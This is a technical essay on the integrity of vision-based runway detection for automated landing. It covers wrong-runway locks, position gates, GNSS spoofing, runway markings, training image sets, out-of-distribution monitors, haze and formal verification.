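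NBAA's *Bizav Safety Experts Share Tips on Preventing Runway Incursions* (2025) cites 56.6 million US takeoffs and landings in 2024. If half of those were landings, about nine wrong-surface events occurred per million landings, or one in 108,000. This estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude, because the events and the traffic figure come from different years and some events probably went unreported.

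Nobody has measured how often a camera system in service locks onto the wrong runway. Two of the published detector benchmarks left out images with several labelled runways, the most relevant ones here. Thys and colleagues assume a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per approach for all vision faults caused by the scene, about 17 times the rate at which pilots line up with the wrong surface. With a fault budget of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, the monitor may miss at most one fault in 1,000. Even if a camera locked onto wrong surfaces only as often as pilots do, the system would have to catch about 98% of these faults, and the residual test can't do that.

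### How accurate a position gate must be

An obvious defence is a gate, which rejects the camera's position estimate if it is too far from an estimate from another source. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a landing system at the autonomous-flight company Xwing with a "health monitor" whose checks include "Is this the expected runway?" The monitor also looks for large jumps in position, and the wider system compares the camera's result with the ILS and with satellite and inertial navigation. A jump check would catch a switch between runways during the approach, but not a lock that was wrong from the first image. The paper's sample hazard table lists failure to detect the runway, but not detection of the wrong one.

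The accuracy a gate needs depends on the distance S between the runways. Let σ be the standard deviation of the independent position in the same direction. The camera's error is much smaller and can be left out. The gate accepts the camera's position if it lies within a distance G of the independent one.

A gate that is too narrow rejects the right runway. To do so no more than once in 100,000 comparisons, with normally distributed errors, G must be at least 4.4σ. A gate that is too wide accepts the wrong runway, which happens if the independent position is off by more than S − G towards the wrong answer. To keep that below one in 1,000, S − G must be at least 3.1σ. Adding the two conditions gives

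$$\sigma \le \frac{S}{4.4 + 3.1} = \frac{S}{7.5}$$

If the designer takes no credit for the rarity of the fault, as GBAS takes none for the rarity of storms, the gate alone must meet the full 2 × 10⁻⁷. The 3.1 then becomes 5.1. The results, rounded down, are:

| Surfaces | Separation | Largest σ, one miss in 1,000 | Largest σ, no credit for rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle runway 16R and taxiway T (1999) | 183 m | 24 m | 19 m |
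| Parallel runways in the first example | 229 m | 30 m | 24 m |
| Upper limit of what Cardosi calls closely spaced | 305 m | 40 m | 32 m |

These requirements are modest. A satellite solution that meets the Category I accuracy requirement of 16 m (95%) has a σ of about 8 m. A gate can therefore identify the runway using a position too inaccurate for landing, provided that the position errors are independent of the camera's.

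### When the gate and the camera fail together

When satellite navigation fails, the inertial unit has to supply the sideways position for the gate. A navigation-grade unit typically drifts by about one nautical mile per hour, or 0.5 m/s. If that figure is one standard deviation and the error grows steadily, σ reaches 30 m after a minute and about 77 m after the 150 seconds of a precision approach. A gate of 133 m, which suited a σ of 30 m, would then reject the right runway about 9% of the time and accept the wrong one about 11% of the time. A unit corrected by good satellite data just before the outage could be more accurate for a while.

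The inertial position must also be independent of the camera. Once a filter that combines camera and inertial data accepts measurements of the wrong runway, its position estimate becomes biased towards that runway. A gate that uses this estimate will then accept more measurements of the wrong runway and reject those of the right one. A designer could avoid this by using a separate inertial solution that never receives camera data, or by identifying the runways while satellite navigation is still available and then tracking the same runway from image to image.

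Spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, is harder to deal with than an outage. Suppose a spoofer gradually shifts the satellite position 229 m to the right. The autopilot keeps the reported position on the centre line of the right-hand runway, which brings the aircraft onto the centre line of the left-hand one. The camera image shows a runway straight ahead, where the assigned runway would be if the satellite position were correct. The software uses the assigned runway's coordinates for the runway in the image, so the camera's position has the same 229 m error as the satellite position, and the gate measures a difference of zero.

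A smaller shift may be enough. With the 133 m gate, any shift between about 96 and 133 m lets both runways pass, and the detector's score then determines which one is chosen. Thys and colleagues suggest using an external position to limit the part of the image searched for the runway, which reduces false detections when the position is right. At a range of 4 km, however, a 229 m shift puts the assigned runway about 420 pixels from its predicted position in the image, possibly outside the search area.

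In this design, undetected spoofing would not trigger the switch to the camera. This makes spoofing a common-cause fault, in which one false signal moves the aircraft, causes the gate to err and selects the wrong coordinates.

### Heading, numbers and lights

A heading gate compares the direction of the runway in the image with that of the assigned runway. It works well for crossing runways, but it can't distinguish parallel runways, which have the same heading and account for most wrong-surface landings. The runway number is not a dependable substitute for a measured heading, because parallel runways can have different numbers. Miami named its three parallel runways 8L, 8R and 9 because pilots had been lining up with a new runway even before it opened, and these names matched what they expected to see.

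Reading the painted number would identify a runway directly. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026), which concerns taxiing aircraft, notes that a long painted line fixes the aircraft's position only sideways, while a compact marking such as a number also fixes it along the line. The paper also notes that a matching method always finds a best alignment, even when every possible alignment is bad, so the system has to recognise that case.

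The runway number is hard to read until late in the approach. US runway numbers are about 18 m long and 6 m wide, but the camera views them at a shallow angle. With Bruvik and colleagues' camera, a digit would be about 22 pixels wide and 4 pixels tall at 2 km, and about 11 pixels tall at the Category I decision height.

Glare can also hide painted markings. Soon after Seattle's taxiway T opened in 1999, pilots cleared for runway 16R began lining up with it, and three landed on it. Cardosi reports that this tended to happen in winter, when sun followed rain and the wet surfaces looked like "three sheets of aluminum foil" with no visible markings. The airport painted an X on the taxiway in 2000 and a larger one in 2003. Cardosi objects to a further proposal for painted warnings because pilots choose which surface to land on while they are still miles from the threshold.

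Seattle then installed flashing approach lights on the runways and kept the approach lights of 16R on during the day. Lights are visible from further away than paint, and taxiways have different lights from runways. A camera system could compare the light pattern with the airport's chart, but two parallel runways may have the same lights. In San Francisco, the lights on 28R made it easier to mistake it for 28L, which would normally have had them too. There is also little evidence on how well detectors handle lights, since *LARD 2.0* contains no night images.

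### Matching several runways at once

A detector that finds two parallel runways can tell them apart by their arrangement. The aircraft's rough heading shows which end it is approaching, so the left runway in the image must be the left one on the map. The runways' eight corners also supply 16 measurements for the same six unknowns. Detecting both runways resolves the first example even though they are identical.

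The method fails if the detector finds only one of the two runways. The other may be dark, hidden or outside the picture. At the decision height, a runway 229 m to the side is about 15° off the centre line, which is outside a narrow lens's field of view.

When there are three parallel surfaces, missing one can shift the whole match by one place, as happened to the Air Canada crew. The spacing may reveal the shift. In 1999, Seattle's two runways were 244 m apart and the taxiway was another 183 m to the west. Suppose the detector misses the eastern runway and the software mistakes the western runway and the taxiway for the two runways. At 4 km, these surfaces appear about 336 pixels apart, instead of the 448 expected for the runways. The solver can fit this spacing by placing the aircraft 5.3 km away, but the runway should be 84 pixels wide at that distance, whereas the taxiway measures 101.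 If the surfaces were identical and equally spaced, the shifted match would fit perfectly.

### Listing the wrong candidates in advance

Most faults of a learned detector have no natural limit, but the surfaces it could mistake for the runway at a mapped airport are already on the map. For each approach, an engineer can list every other runway, every long taxiway and the runways of nearby airports. The map gives the position error each would cause. The engineer can then calculate at what distance the residual test would detect the mistake and how accurate the independent position must be to rule it out.

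Air traffic control already uses lists of this kind. The FAA's Approach Runway Verification alerts controllers when an arriving aircraft is lined up with the wrong surface. The FAA says engineers adapt it to each airport's runways and procedures before controllers can use it. For one airport, the FAA lists alerts for a closed runway, a taxiway and a wrong airport. According to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026), the function operates at more than 260 facilities. For pilots, the agency publishes *Arrival Alert Notices (AAN)*, which show the approach to airports where aircraft have often lined up with the wrong surface.

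The ground alerts are a further defence, but they can come late. An older function that Cardosi describes warns of a taxiway landing when the aircraft is within 3,000 ft (914 m) or 20 seconds of it. A ground system that relied on positions broadcast by the aircraft would also use the false position if the aircraft's satellite navigation were spoofed.

The size of this fault is easier to bound than that of an ionospheric error, because the distance between two runways, such as 229 m, is fixed, while the next storm may produce a steeper gradient than any on record. An operator could also use the list much as GBAS uses geometry screening, and allow camera approaches only where every listed surface is far enough from the intended runway for the aircraft's independent position to tell them apart. With the inertial drift assumed above, the required separation would reach about 580 m by the end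 of a 150-second approach, which excludes all the closely spaced parallel runways.

The list's accuracy depends on the map, which may lack a new taxiway or a temporary closure, and the list does not cover roads or other objects that resemble a runway. It also contains no probabilities. How often a detector will select the neighbouring runway depends on lighting, paint and training images, and until someone measures that rate, the safest assumption is that it will always select the wrong runway.

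## Runways and markings unlike the training data

Even in clear daylight, a detector can find the assigned runway but misplace its corners because the runway looks different from those in the training images. A map helps with neighbouring runways, whose positions rarely change, but helps less with recent changes such as fresh paint or snow.

### What varies from one runway to another

*LARD* describes a standard layout. A line marks the landing threshold, followed by a row of stripes nicknamed the piano, the runway's number, and an aiming point 300 m beyond the threshold. Real runways depart from this layout in many ways:

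| Variation | What the camera may see | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| National standards | Small differences, such as "8" in the United States where ICAO rules require "08" | Little effect on the corners, more on a system that reads markings |
| Displaced threshold | Pavement before the landing threshold, with arrows leading up to it | Two plausible places for the near corners |
| Closed runway | Large crosses, yellow in the United States and white under ICAO rules | Accurate corners on a runway that nobody may use |
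| Construction work | A temporary threshold, perhaps with the old one still visible | Near corners at the old threshold |
| Worn or repainted lines | Faint stripes, or old paint beside new | An edge at the wrong line |
| Rubber deposits | Dark streaks where aircraft touch down | Hidden aiming point, but usually clear corners |
| Snow | Hidden edges, or a cleared strip narrower than the runway | A runway that looks too narrow and therefore too far away |
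| Grass or gravel | No paint, and edges that blend into the surroundings | No sharp corners |

### Tracing two errors from the paint to the position

Suppose an aircraft is 2 km from the landing threshold and about 120 m high, on a 3° descent along the centre line. The runway is 50 m wide and extends 3,000 m beyond the threshold. The camera is the one Bruvik and colleagues simulate, with an error of one pixel in each coordinate.

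In the first example, the airport has displaced the threshold by 300 m because of an obstacle under the approach path. The 300 m of pavement before the threshold still looks like runway, and the network places the near corners where the pavement begins. Each near corner is therefore about 16 pixels too far out and 78 pixels too low in the image. The solver pairs these points with the stored coordinates of the landing threshold, so its position estimate is 296 m closer to the threshold than the aircraft is.

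The reported height is 125 m, but at the reported distance the descent path is only 105 m high. The aircraft therefore appears to be 20 m above the path. If guidance follows the camera, it steers the aircraft lower, towards the obstacle.

In the second example, snow covers a 5 m wide strip along the first part of the left edge. The network puts the near left corner at the border between snow and asphalt, 18 pixels too far to the right. This makes the near end look 45 m wide instead of 50 m, so the solver places the aircraft farther away and higher than it is. The table also includes a case where snow covers the whole left edge.

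| Cause | Error in distance | Error in height | Sideways error | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced threshold | 296 m too short | 5 m too high | None | 11 |
| Snow at the near left corner | 215 m too long | 19 m too high | 5 m | 5 |
| Snow along the whole left edge | 232 m too long | 20 m too high | 3 m | 9 |

The residual test rejects an image only above 23, so it would usually accept all three. The snow-covered corner passes even though its error is larger than the 14 pixels at which the test catches a typical fault. Seen from the centre line, a sideways error in a near corner can be almost entirely explained by a change in the estimated pose, so only about 1% of the squared error remains in the residual, compared with an average of 25%. About half would remain if the same error were in a far corner.

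An exact orientation from another sensor would expose all three faults, because the squared residual would exceed 100, well above the threshold of about 31. However, a change of only about 0.15° in the fitted pitch is enough to hide these faults, so the sensor's pitch would have to be considerably more accurate than that. Comparison with satellite navigation would also reveal errors of 200 to 300 m, as long as the satellite service is working.

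Both examples assume that the network puts the corner in the wrong place. It might instead use the surrounding markings to locate the corner correctly, or give the corner a large uncertainty, which would enlarge the protection level. The runway benchmarks discussed so far do not test either situation.

### How researchers collect runway images

In 2023 there was no public set of runway images from the viewpoint of a landing aircraft. The *LARD* team generated most of theirs with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite pictures. No open database listed runway corners either, so the team marked them by hand, once per runway. Software then calculated where the corners appear from any camera position, so any number of images could be generated without further hand labeling.

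The training set had 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set had 2,221 generated images of 79 other runways and 103 hand-labelled real images from landing videos, mostly filmed in the cockpit. Later releases contain about 1,800 real images.

The 14,433 training images show only 32 runways, an average of about 450 images per runway. Images of the same runway show the same paint from different positions, so for learning how markings vary, the set is closer to 32 examples than to 14,433.

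Bougacha and colleagues greatly increased that number in *LARD 2.0*. They started from the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 that had good enough imagery and together have about 980 runways. They rendered each scene with five sources, three based on satellite pictures and two flight simulators. They reserved half the airports for testing.

At 30 images per runway and source, this should have produced about 147,000 images, but only about 110,000 remain. The team discarded the rest for reasons such as camera positions inside a hillside and missing or badly degraded runway markings. They also required threshold stripes, which excludes smaller runways with other markings. These choices make the labels more reliable but remove many of the runways where a detector is most likely to fail.

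Two other teams used private collections of real photographs. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) combined photographs from a camera-equipped aircraft in the United States with images from the X-Plane 12 flight simulator. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* used only photographs from real approaches.

| Image set | Images | Airports | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
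| *LARD* (2023) | 16,654 synthetic, 103 real | 56 for the synthetic images, 36 for the real ones | Mostly clear daylight |
| *LARD 2.0* (2026) | About 110,000 synthetic | 260 | Optimal weather, no night images |
| Chigot and colleagues (2025) | 1,000 real and 10,000 synthetic for training, 400 real for testing | 19 real and 199 synthetic for training, 8 for testing | Day and night |
| *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) | 8,125 real | 115 | Day, night and various weather |

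These descriptions cover airports, distances, weather and light, but not how many images show a displaced threshold, a closed-runway cross or a snow-covered runway edge.

### Results at unseen airports and on real photographs

Chigot and colleagues compared training on real images, synthetic images and a mixture of both. They tested each network on 200 daytime and 200 night-time photographs from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. The real training images all showed daytime scenes, while half of the synthetic ones showed night. The scores are average precision, taken over overlap requirements from 50 to 95%:

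| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6% | 15.2% |
| Synthetic only | 57.6% | 43.2% |
| Mixed | 66.8% | 43.4% |
| Mixed, with an adjustment for the difference in style | 67.5% | 43.8% |

The adjustment in the last row penalises the network during training when its internal values for real and synthetic runways differ. It improved on simple mixing by less than one percentage point, too small a gain to mean much with 200 test images.

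A network trained only on real daytime images lost about three quarters of its score at night. Training on simulated night scenes recovered much of that loss without any real night-time photographs, but the best night-time score was still more than 20 points below the daytime one. Simulating displaced thresholds or snow-covered edges would probably help in the same way, but engineers have to know which conditions to simulate.

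Training on synthetic images worked as well as training on real ones by day, but this comparison has limits. The real images came from only 19 airports, and many looked alike. Their labels came from satellite positions and contained some errors. The network had already been trained on a large public collection of everyday photographs. Chigot and colleagues suggest this may explain why it worked on real runways after training on simulated ones.

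Bougacha and colleagues found that a network trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from four other sources. The network had apparently adapted to the simulator's runway models and textures. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. All the test images were synthetic, so the experiment does not show how much this variety helps on real photographs.

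Bougacha and colleagues also tested runways just outside the permitted approach cone. A network trained only on runways inside the cone still detected about 57% of those outside it. Adding such runways to the training set raised this to 95%, but the network then reported more runways that the operational design domain excludes. Because a detector can still work outside its domain, a detection does not prove that the aircraft is inside it.

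### What an out-of-distribution detector measures

Since training images can't cover everything, engineers can add a detector that rejects unfamiliar images. It calculates a score for how unusual an image is. Dario and colleagues review several ways to do this:

- **Image statistics.** The score measures how far properties such as brightness lie from their usual values.
- **Reconstruction.** A second network learns to compress and restore training images, and the score is the error it makes on the new image.
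- **Internal values.** The score is the distance between the runway detector's internal values for the new image and those for the training images.
- **Output.** The score comes from the runway detector's own confidence.

Dario and colleagues would class only the first two as out-of-distribution detectors. Internal values and outputs depend on the network as well as the image, so an unusual score may come from the network or the image.

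An image is unfamiliar if its score s exceeds a threshold q, which engineers usually set using familiar images:

$$P(s > q \mid \text{familiar image}) = \alpha$$

With α at 1%, the detector rejects one familiar image in 100. The equation sets only this false-alarm rate. The share of unfamiliar images the detector catches depends on their scores, which nobody knows in advance.

Even the false-alarm rate may not carry over to new runways. Dario and colleagues built a monitor that checks four statistical properties of each image. Rejecting 1% of images at each end of each property's range would reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. On images of new runways, including some from outside the approach cone, the monitor rejected 19%.

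On the artificially degraded test images, the results at the middle of three levels of severity were:

| Change to the image | Images with a detection error | Errors caught by image statistics | All images rejected by image statistics | Errors caught by internal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Brightness | 45% | 99% | 98% | 28% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
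| Fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% |
| Frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The image-statistics monitor caught every error caused by noise, but only because it rejected every noisy image, including the 40% on which the runway detector was right. Frosted blur nearly doubled the number of detection errors, yet the monitor rejected no more images than it did on unaltered images. The blur evidently leaves the four properties close to their usual values.

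An unusual marking would probably be as hard for the monitor to detect as a snow-covered corner, which changes a few hundred pixels in an image of a million or more and hardly affects the overall brightness. Dario and colleagues note that changes in an image's content, such as a new kind of object, are harder to detect than changes in its appearance, such as noise, because the monitor has to interpret the scene.

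*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes a monitor that flags images that lead a vision-based controller to fail. The monitor is a classifier trained using 240,000 images generated for a simulated taxiing aircraft. Several of the images it flagged contained runway markings, which suggests that markings can disturb such a controller. A taxiing aircraft sees markings from a few metres away, though, so this is little evidence about detecting runway corners from 2 km.

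### Why these tests do not give a rate

An integrity calculation needs the probability that an unusual image causes an error and the monitor misses it. For one approach this is at most

$$\sum_a p_a \, e_a \, m_a$$

where p_a is the probability of meeting anomaly a, e_a the probability that it causes a detection error, and m_a the probability that the monitor then accepts the image. Tests like those above measure e_a and m_a for the anomalies that the researchers chose, but not p_a, which depends on airports and seasons.

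Even with the same monitor and threshold, the overall catch rate therefore depends heavily on how common each change is. Image statistics would catch 81% of the resulting errors if the five changes in the table were equally common, but only 24% if nine in ten degraded images had frosted blur and the other four changes split the rest equally.

The sum leaves out any anomaly that researchers did not choose to study. Good results on noise and defocus are no evidence of how well a detector will handle a runway with two sets of threshold markings, just as data from American storms did not predict the gradients over Brazil. Researchers also tend to choose anomalies that are easy to simulate, and these may be easier to detect than the ones they overlook.

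Similarly, the guarantee that Zouzou and colleagues give for their enlarged boxes would not hold for a snow-covered runway if all the images used to set the margins showed clear ones.

A random sample of real approaches would include anomalies that nobody selected, at roughly the rate they occur, but it takes many flights. If an anomaly appears in none of n randomly chosen approaches, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The images in *Keyline Detection with YOLO* come from a curated set of 308 approaches. Even in a random sample of that size, an anomaly that never appeared could still occur on 1% of approaches. Thys and colleagues assume a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per approach for all vision faults. Showing that a particular fault is rarer than that would take about 19,000 approaches without a case.

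### When the stored coordinates are wrong

The opposite mismatch occurs when the network locates the corners correctly but the coordinates in the aircraft's database are out of date. When Bougacha and colleagues labelled their images, the open database they started from was usually wrong by a few metres, and by more where an airport had repainted its runway or the satellite picture was misaligned.

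To correct it, they placed a virtual camera above each threshold, looking straight down, and trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the two corners. They then calculated the corners' coordinates from the camera's known position. Each image source needed its own set of coordinates because the sources place the same runway in slightly different positions. This works for labelling, but an aircraft needs the corners' actual coordinates on the ground, which only a survey can establish.

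Official navigation data should be more accurate than an open database, but it normally follows a 28-day update cycle. Crews receive short-term changes as written notices, which do not alter the stored coordinates. During construction, the camera may therefore capture a temporary threshold while the software still uses the permanent one.

The effect depends on which coordinates are wrong. If all four corners are off by 3 m in the same direction, the position is also off by 3 m, with no residual. A wrong width causes a larger error. If a new edge line is 1 m further in than the old one, the estimated distance at 2 km is about 40 m too long, and the residual is again close to zero.

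The fault experiment by Valentin and colleagues provides direct evidence on this problem. They shifted the reference points at the runway's far end by 184 m, producing the error an outdated database would cause, and the shift was clearly visible in the residuals.

That result may not hold for other cameras and distances. In the 2 km example above, the same error would leave a squared residual of only about 3, far below the threshold, and would change the distance by only about 5 m and the height by only about 3 m. A 184 m error at the near end would leave almost as small a residual, about 4, but make the distance wrong by about 180 m. An accurate near end therefore matters much more than an accurate far end for estimating the camera's position.

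An error in a runway's database entry affects every approach to that runway, by every aircraft with the same data, until someone corrects it. The error is also easier to find because it persists. Airlines could compare camera and satellite positions over many approaches when both systems are working, and look for runways where the two always differ in the same way.

Someone could also alter markings deliberately. The effect on the position would be the same as for a careless repaint, but past records would be little help in estimating how often to expect it. An attacker could also look for a change that leaves no residual, and so deliberately cause the worst case that integrity calculations assume for natural faults. Dario and colleagues mention attacks in which people notice nothing unusual in the image. Such attacks are hard to carry out with paint seen from far away, since one pixel at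 2 km corresponds to 27 cm on the ground. A change that moves a corner by many pixels would have to be several metres in size, and a routine runway inspection would probably find it. Inspections, restricted access to the runway and an independent position source protect against both deliberate and accidental changes.

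## Degraded images: weather, light and lens faults

Haze, sunlight and lens faults are easier to put limits on than what an airport may paint on a runway, because one or two measurable numbers describe most of them. They are the closest counterpart in vision to the ionospheric front, which engineers reduced to a slope, a width, a speed and a total change in delay.

A degraded image can scatter the measured corners at random (noise), shift them consistently (bias), or leave the detector with nothing to measure (loss). Noise enlarges the protection level, provided the network's uncertainty grows with it. Loss interrupts guidance. Bias threatens integrity, especially when it shifts several corners together, because the residual test may then fail to detect it.

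### How each cause affects the corners

| Cause | Change in the image | Main effect | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and haze | Contrast falls with distance | Noise, then loss | Visibility |
| Drops on the lens or window | Blurred or distorted patches | Bias or loss | Size and number of drops |
| Low sun and glare | Stray light, bright streaks | Noise or loss | Angle to the sun |
| Reflections on a wet runway | Mirrored sky or lights, hidden paint | Bias or loss | Wetness, angle to the sun |
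| Night | Lights instead of paint | Loss or bias | Light level |
| Motion blur | All corners smear the same way | Shared bias | Turn rate and exposure time |
| Overexposure | Bright areas spread | Shared bias | Share of saturated pixels |
| Dirt | A dim or blurred patch | Loss | Area covered |
| Defocus | Wider, softer edges | Noise | Width of the blur |
| Dead pixels | A few wrong values | Usually small | Number and position |
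| Calibration drift | The whole image shifts or changes scale | Shared bias | Focal length, camera alignment |

If overexposure makes a runway's bright edge lines spread outward by one pixel on each side, the runway looks slightly too wide and the estimated distance is too short. The error is about 25 m for the camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulate, at 2 km from a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long.

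Runway edge lights can cause a larger error at night, because they may stand a few metres outside the painted edge. If they are 2 m outside and the detector treats them as the edge, the estimated distance is about 150 m too short and the estimated height about 13 m too low. The squared residual is only about 6, far below the test's threshold of 23, so the test would not detect the error. Training on correctly labelled night images could teach a network to allow for the offset. A network without such training may miss the runway altogether, as the one trained on real daytime photographs does in Chigot and colleagues' sample night image.

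Motion blur depends mostly on how fast the aircraft turns. If the nose swings at 2° per second, a 10-millisecond exposure smears every corner by about 2.6 pixels, and a 40-millisecond exposure at night smears it by about 10. Like any shift common to all four corners, this changes the estimated orientation but hardly affects the position. If an inertial unit supplies the orientation instead, the shift produces a position error or a residual.

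Calibration drift can also cause position errors. A camera mount that has turned by 0.1° causes an error of about 3.5 m at 2 km if the inertial unit supplies the orientation, but is harmless if the solver estimates it. In either case, a 1% error in focal length makes the estimated distance wrong by about 20 m at that range. This error leaves almost no residual and recurs on every approach until someone recalibrates the camera. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* warns that an integrity monitor usually cannot ignore calibration bias.

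A drop on the window is too close to be in focus, so it blurs or distorts a patch of the image. Drops and dirt stay in the same part of the image while the runway grows, and software can use this difference to recognise them. Detecting lines also helps, since a drop that covers a runway corner leaves most of the adjoining edge visible. In the training images for *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, 85% of runway corners were visible on average, compared with 94% of the lines. To determine the distance to the threshold, the lines must include one that crosses the runway. The two edges and the centre line are parallel, so their image stays the same when the camera moves along the runway at a constant height.

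### How haze hides a runway edge

Haze scatters light out of the path between the runway and the camera. The difference in brightness between two neighbouring surfaces, such as an edge line and the grass beside it, falls exponentially with distance:

$$\Delta I(d) = \Delta I_0 \, e^{-\beta d}, \qquad \beta \approx \frac{3}{V}$$

Here ΔI₀ is the difference in perfectly clear air, d is the distance, and β is the share of light lost per kilometre. The visibility V is the distance at which the contrast of a black object against the sky falls to 5%.

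Suppose the line and the grass differ by 60 of the camera's 255 brightness levels in clear air, and the exposure stays the same. In a visibility of 5 km, the difference is

$$60 \, e^{-3 \times 2/5} \approx 18 \ \text{levels at 2 km}, \qquad 60 \, e^{-3 \times 4/5} \approx 5 \ \text{levels at 4 km}$$

Doubling the distance squares the fraction that remains, from 0.30 to 0.09. Other visibilities give:

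| Visibility | Difference at 2 km | Difference at 4 km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 33 levels | 18 levels |
| 5 km | 18 levels | 5 levels |
| 3 km | 8 levels | 1 level |
| 0.8 km | 0.03 levels | None |

ICAO allows Category I approaches in visibility as low as 800 m. A camera could not detect the painted edge from 2 km in such weather. Pilots rely on the approach lights, which are far brighter than paint and show through much thicker fog.

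Haze makes an edge harder to locate long before the edge disappears. If lens blur spreads an edge over two pixels and the camera's noise is two brightness levels, the noise moves the apparent edge in a single row of pixels by about 4/ΔI pixels, where ΔI is the difference in brightness levels across the edge. The shift is 0.07 pixels in clear air. In 5 km visibility, it is 0.2 pixels at a distance of 2 km and 0.7 pixels at 4 km. Averaging over many rows would reduce these shifts, but a network may not use the image that efficiently.

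Haze can also cause a bias, because the far end of the runway fades first. When the aircraft is at 4 km in the same haze, the far end is 7 km away and differs from the grass by less than one level. If the network places the far corners 600 m too close, where the edge is only slightly clearer, the solver's height estimate is about 31 m too low. The squared residual is about 11, so the test would usually accept the image.

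### An example threat space

A threat space for a daytime approach could combine haze, sun and exposure. Let a be the exposure factor, which is 1 for a correctly exposed image and 0.5 for one that is half as bright as it should be. The brightness difference at the runway edge is then

$$\Delta I = \Delta I_0 \, a \, e^{-3d/V}$$

as long as the paint does not saturate the camera. This equation links the parameters much as D = w × g links those of an ionospheric front. The bounds below are illustrative and do not come from measurements:

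| Parameter | Bounds | Possible check in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 3 km or more | Airport weather report, or the image itself |
| Angle between the sun and the camera's axis | 10 to 180° | Clock, position and heading |
| Exposure factor | 0.25 to 2 | Brightness of the image |

The model also excludes two combinations of permitted values:

- The sun within 60° of the camera's axis and visibility below 5 km, on the grounds that thicker haze weakens direct sunlight too much for strong glare.
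- An exposure factor outside 0.7 to 1.4 with the sun more than 60° away, because the automatic exposure then has no very bright area to mislead it.

At 2 km, the worst permitted case is glare with an exposure factor of 0.25 and a visibility of 5 km. This leaves a difference of about 4.5 levels and an edge error of 0.9 pixels in a single row. Without the exclusions, the same glare could coincide with a visibility of 3 km, which would reduce the difference to 2 levels and increase the edge error to 2 pixels. The exclusions roughly halve the worst error, and an engineer would have to justify them with data, for instance by checking whether strong glare occurs above a shallow layer of fog.

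Airports have decades of visibility records, so it is better known how often haze occurs than how often runways have unusual paint. The aircraft could also estimate the visibility from the image by comparing the paint with the grass at each end of the runway. With the aircraft 2 km away and a visibility of 5 km, the paint would differ from the grass by 18 brightness levels at the near end and 3 at the far end, and the ratio of these differences gives the visibility. This assumes that the paint is equally bright at both ends.

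Using a single value for visibility is a simplification, like assuming a straight ionospheric front. Fog drifts in banks, and a sensor beside the runway measures the air near the ground, while the camera looks down along a slanted path. A larger gap is that no formula converts 4.5 brightness levels into a network's corner error, whereas the ionospheric model has one for converting a gradient into a range error. Engineers have to measure that relationship for the network and repeat the measurement whenever they retrain it.

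### Tests under controlled degradation

In *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues landed a simulated Boeing 747 at Toulouse in six scenes: clear, facing the sun, overcast, early in the day, cloudy and snowy. They used conventional image processing rather than a neural network to locate the runway's centre line. In bright midday sun, the sideways error had a standard deviation of about 0.1 m. In darker images, the error reached almost 2 m when the aircraft was far from the runway, and touchdown could be up to about 3 m off the centre line.

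These errors are small compared with an alert limit of 40 m, but the scenes did not include fog. The simulation also guided the aircraft using its true position whenever the software lost the runway, so a lost detection could not cause a failed landing. Kraïem and colleagues add that real vision measurements often contain many outliers and noise that changes over time, which a normal distribution does not describe.

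Theau and Ducoffe report much larger errors for a neural network. They searched for the worst combination of roll and contrast for each of 100 images. With rolls of up to 10° and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, a two-second search per image found combinations that raised the median position error above 1,000 m. With rolls of up to 30° and contrast between 0.4 and 2.5 times the original, the network failed on almost every image.

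The test counts only errors above 1,000 m as failures. That is 25 times the horizontal alert limit, so an image can pass and still give a dangerously wrong position. A missed runway counts as an error of 5,000 m, so the failure rate includes both misleading positions and missed runways.

Within about 2.6 km of the runway, allowing rolls of up to about 15° was enough to make more than 90% of images fail, whereas farther out it took about 30°. The training data may partly explain this difference, because the detector learned from *LARD 2.0*, which allows smaller roll angles close to the runway than far out.

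The contrast changes are a poor substitute for haze. The lowest contrast in the test is 0.4 times the original, which haze with a visibility of 6.5 km already produces at a distance of 2 km. Haze also reduces contrast more at the far end of the runway than at the near end, while the test applies one factor to the whole image.

To add realistic fog to a finished image, software needs the distance to the point shown in each pixel, which flight simulators have. Two of the five image sources that Bougacha and colleagues use can simulate weather, but the team used only optimal weather because the satellite-based sources cannot reproduce anything else.

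### What a proof about pixels covers

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a network's output stays within specified limits for every image in a mathematically defined set, whereas tests cover only a limited number of images.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, checked whether image changes could push a network's pose estimate past an acceptable error, using overhead pictures of a parked airliner with 23 keypoints. They first set the largest acceptable pose error and calculated how far each keypoint could move without exceeding it. They then defined a set of images containing an original, several altered versions and every possible blend of these. Finally, a verification program calculated bounds on the network's output over the whole set.

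The largest whole-image changes verified were two brightness levels out of 255 and 1% in contrast. With a permitted error of 15° in each rotation angle and a corresponding limit on position, the program confirmed that the error stayed within the limits for 88.5% of images under the brightness change and 87.4% under the contrast change. Tightening the limits by a third reduced both figures to 56%. An unconfirmed image may still be safe, because the program's bounds are conservative.

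The proof covers the keypoints, but Luo and colleagues checked the step from keypoints to pose by sampling. At the looser limits, about 0.3% of the extreme keypoint errors they tried gave a pose outside the limits.

These image changes are tiny compared with those caused by weather. Haze that removes 1% of the contrast at 2 km corresponds to a visibility of about 600 km, which is farther than in dust-free air.

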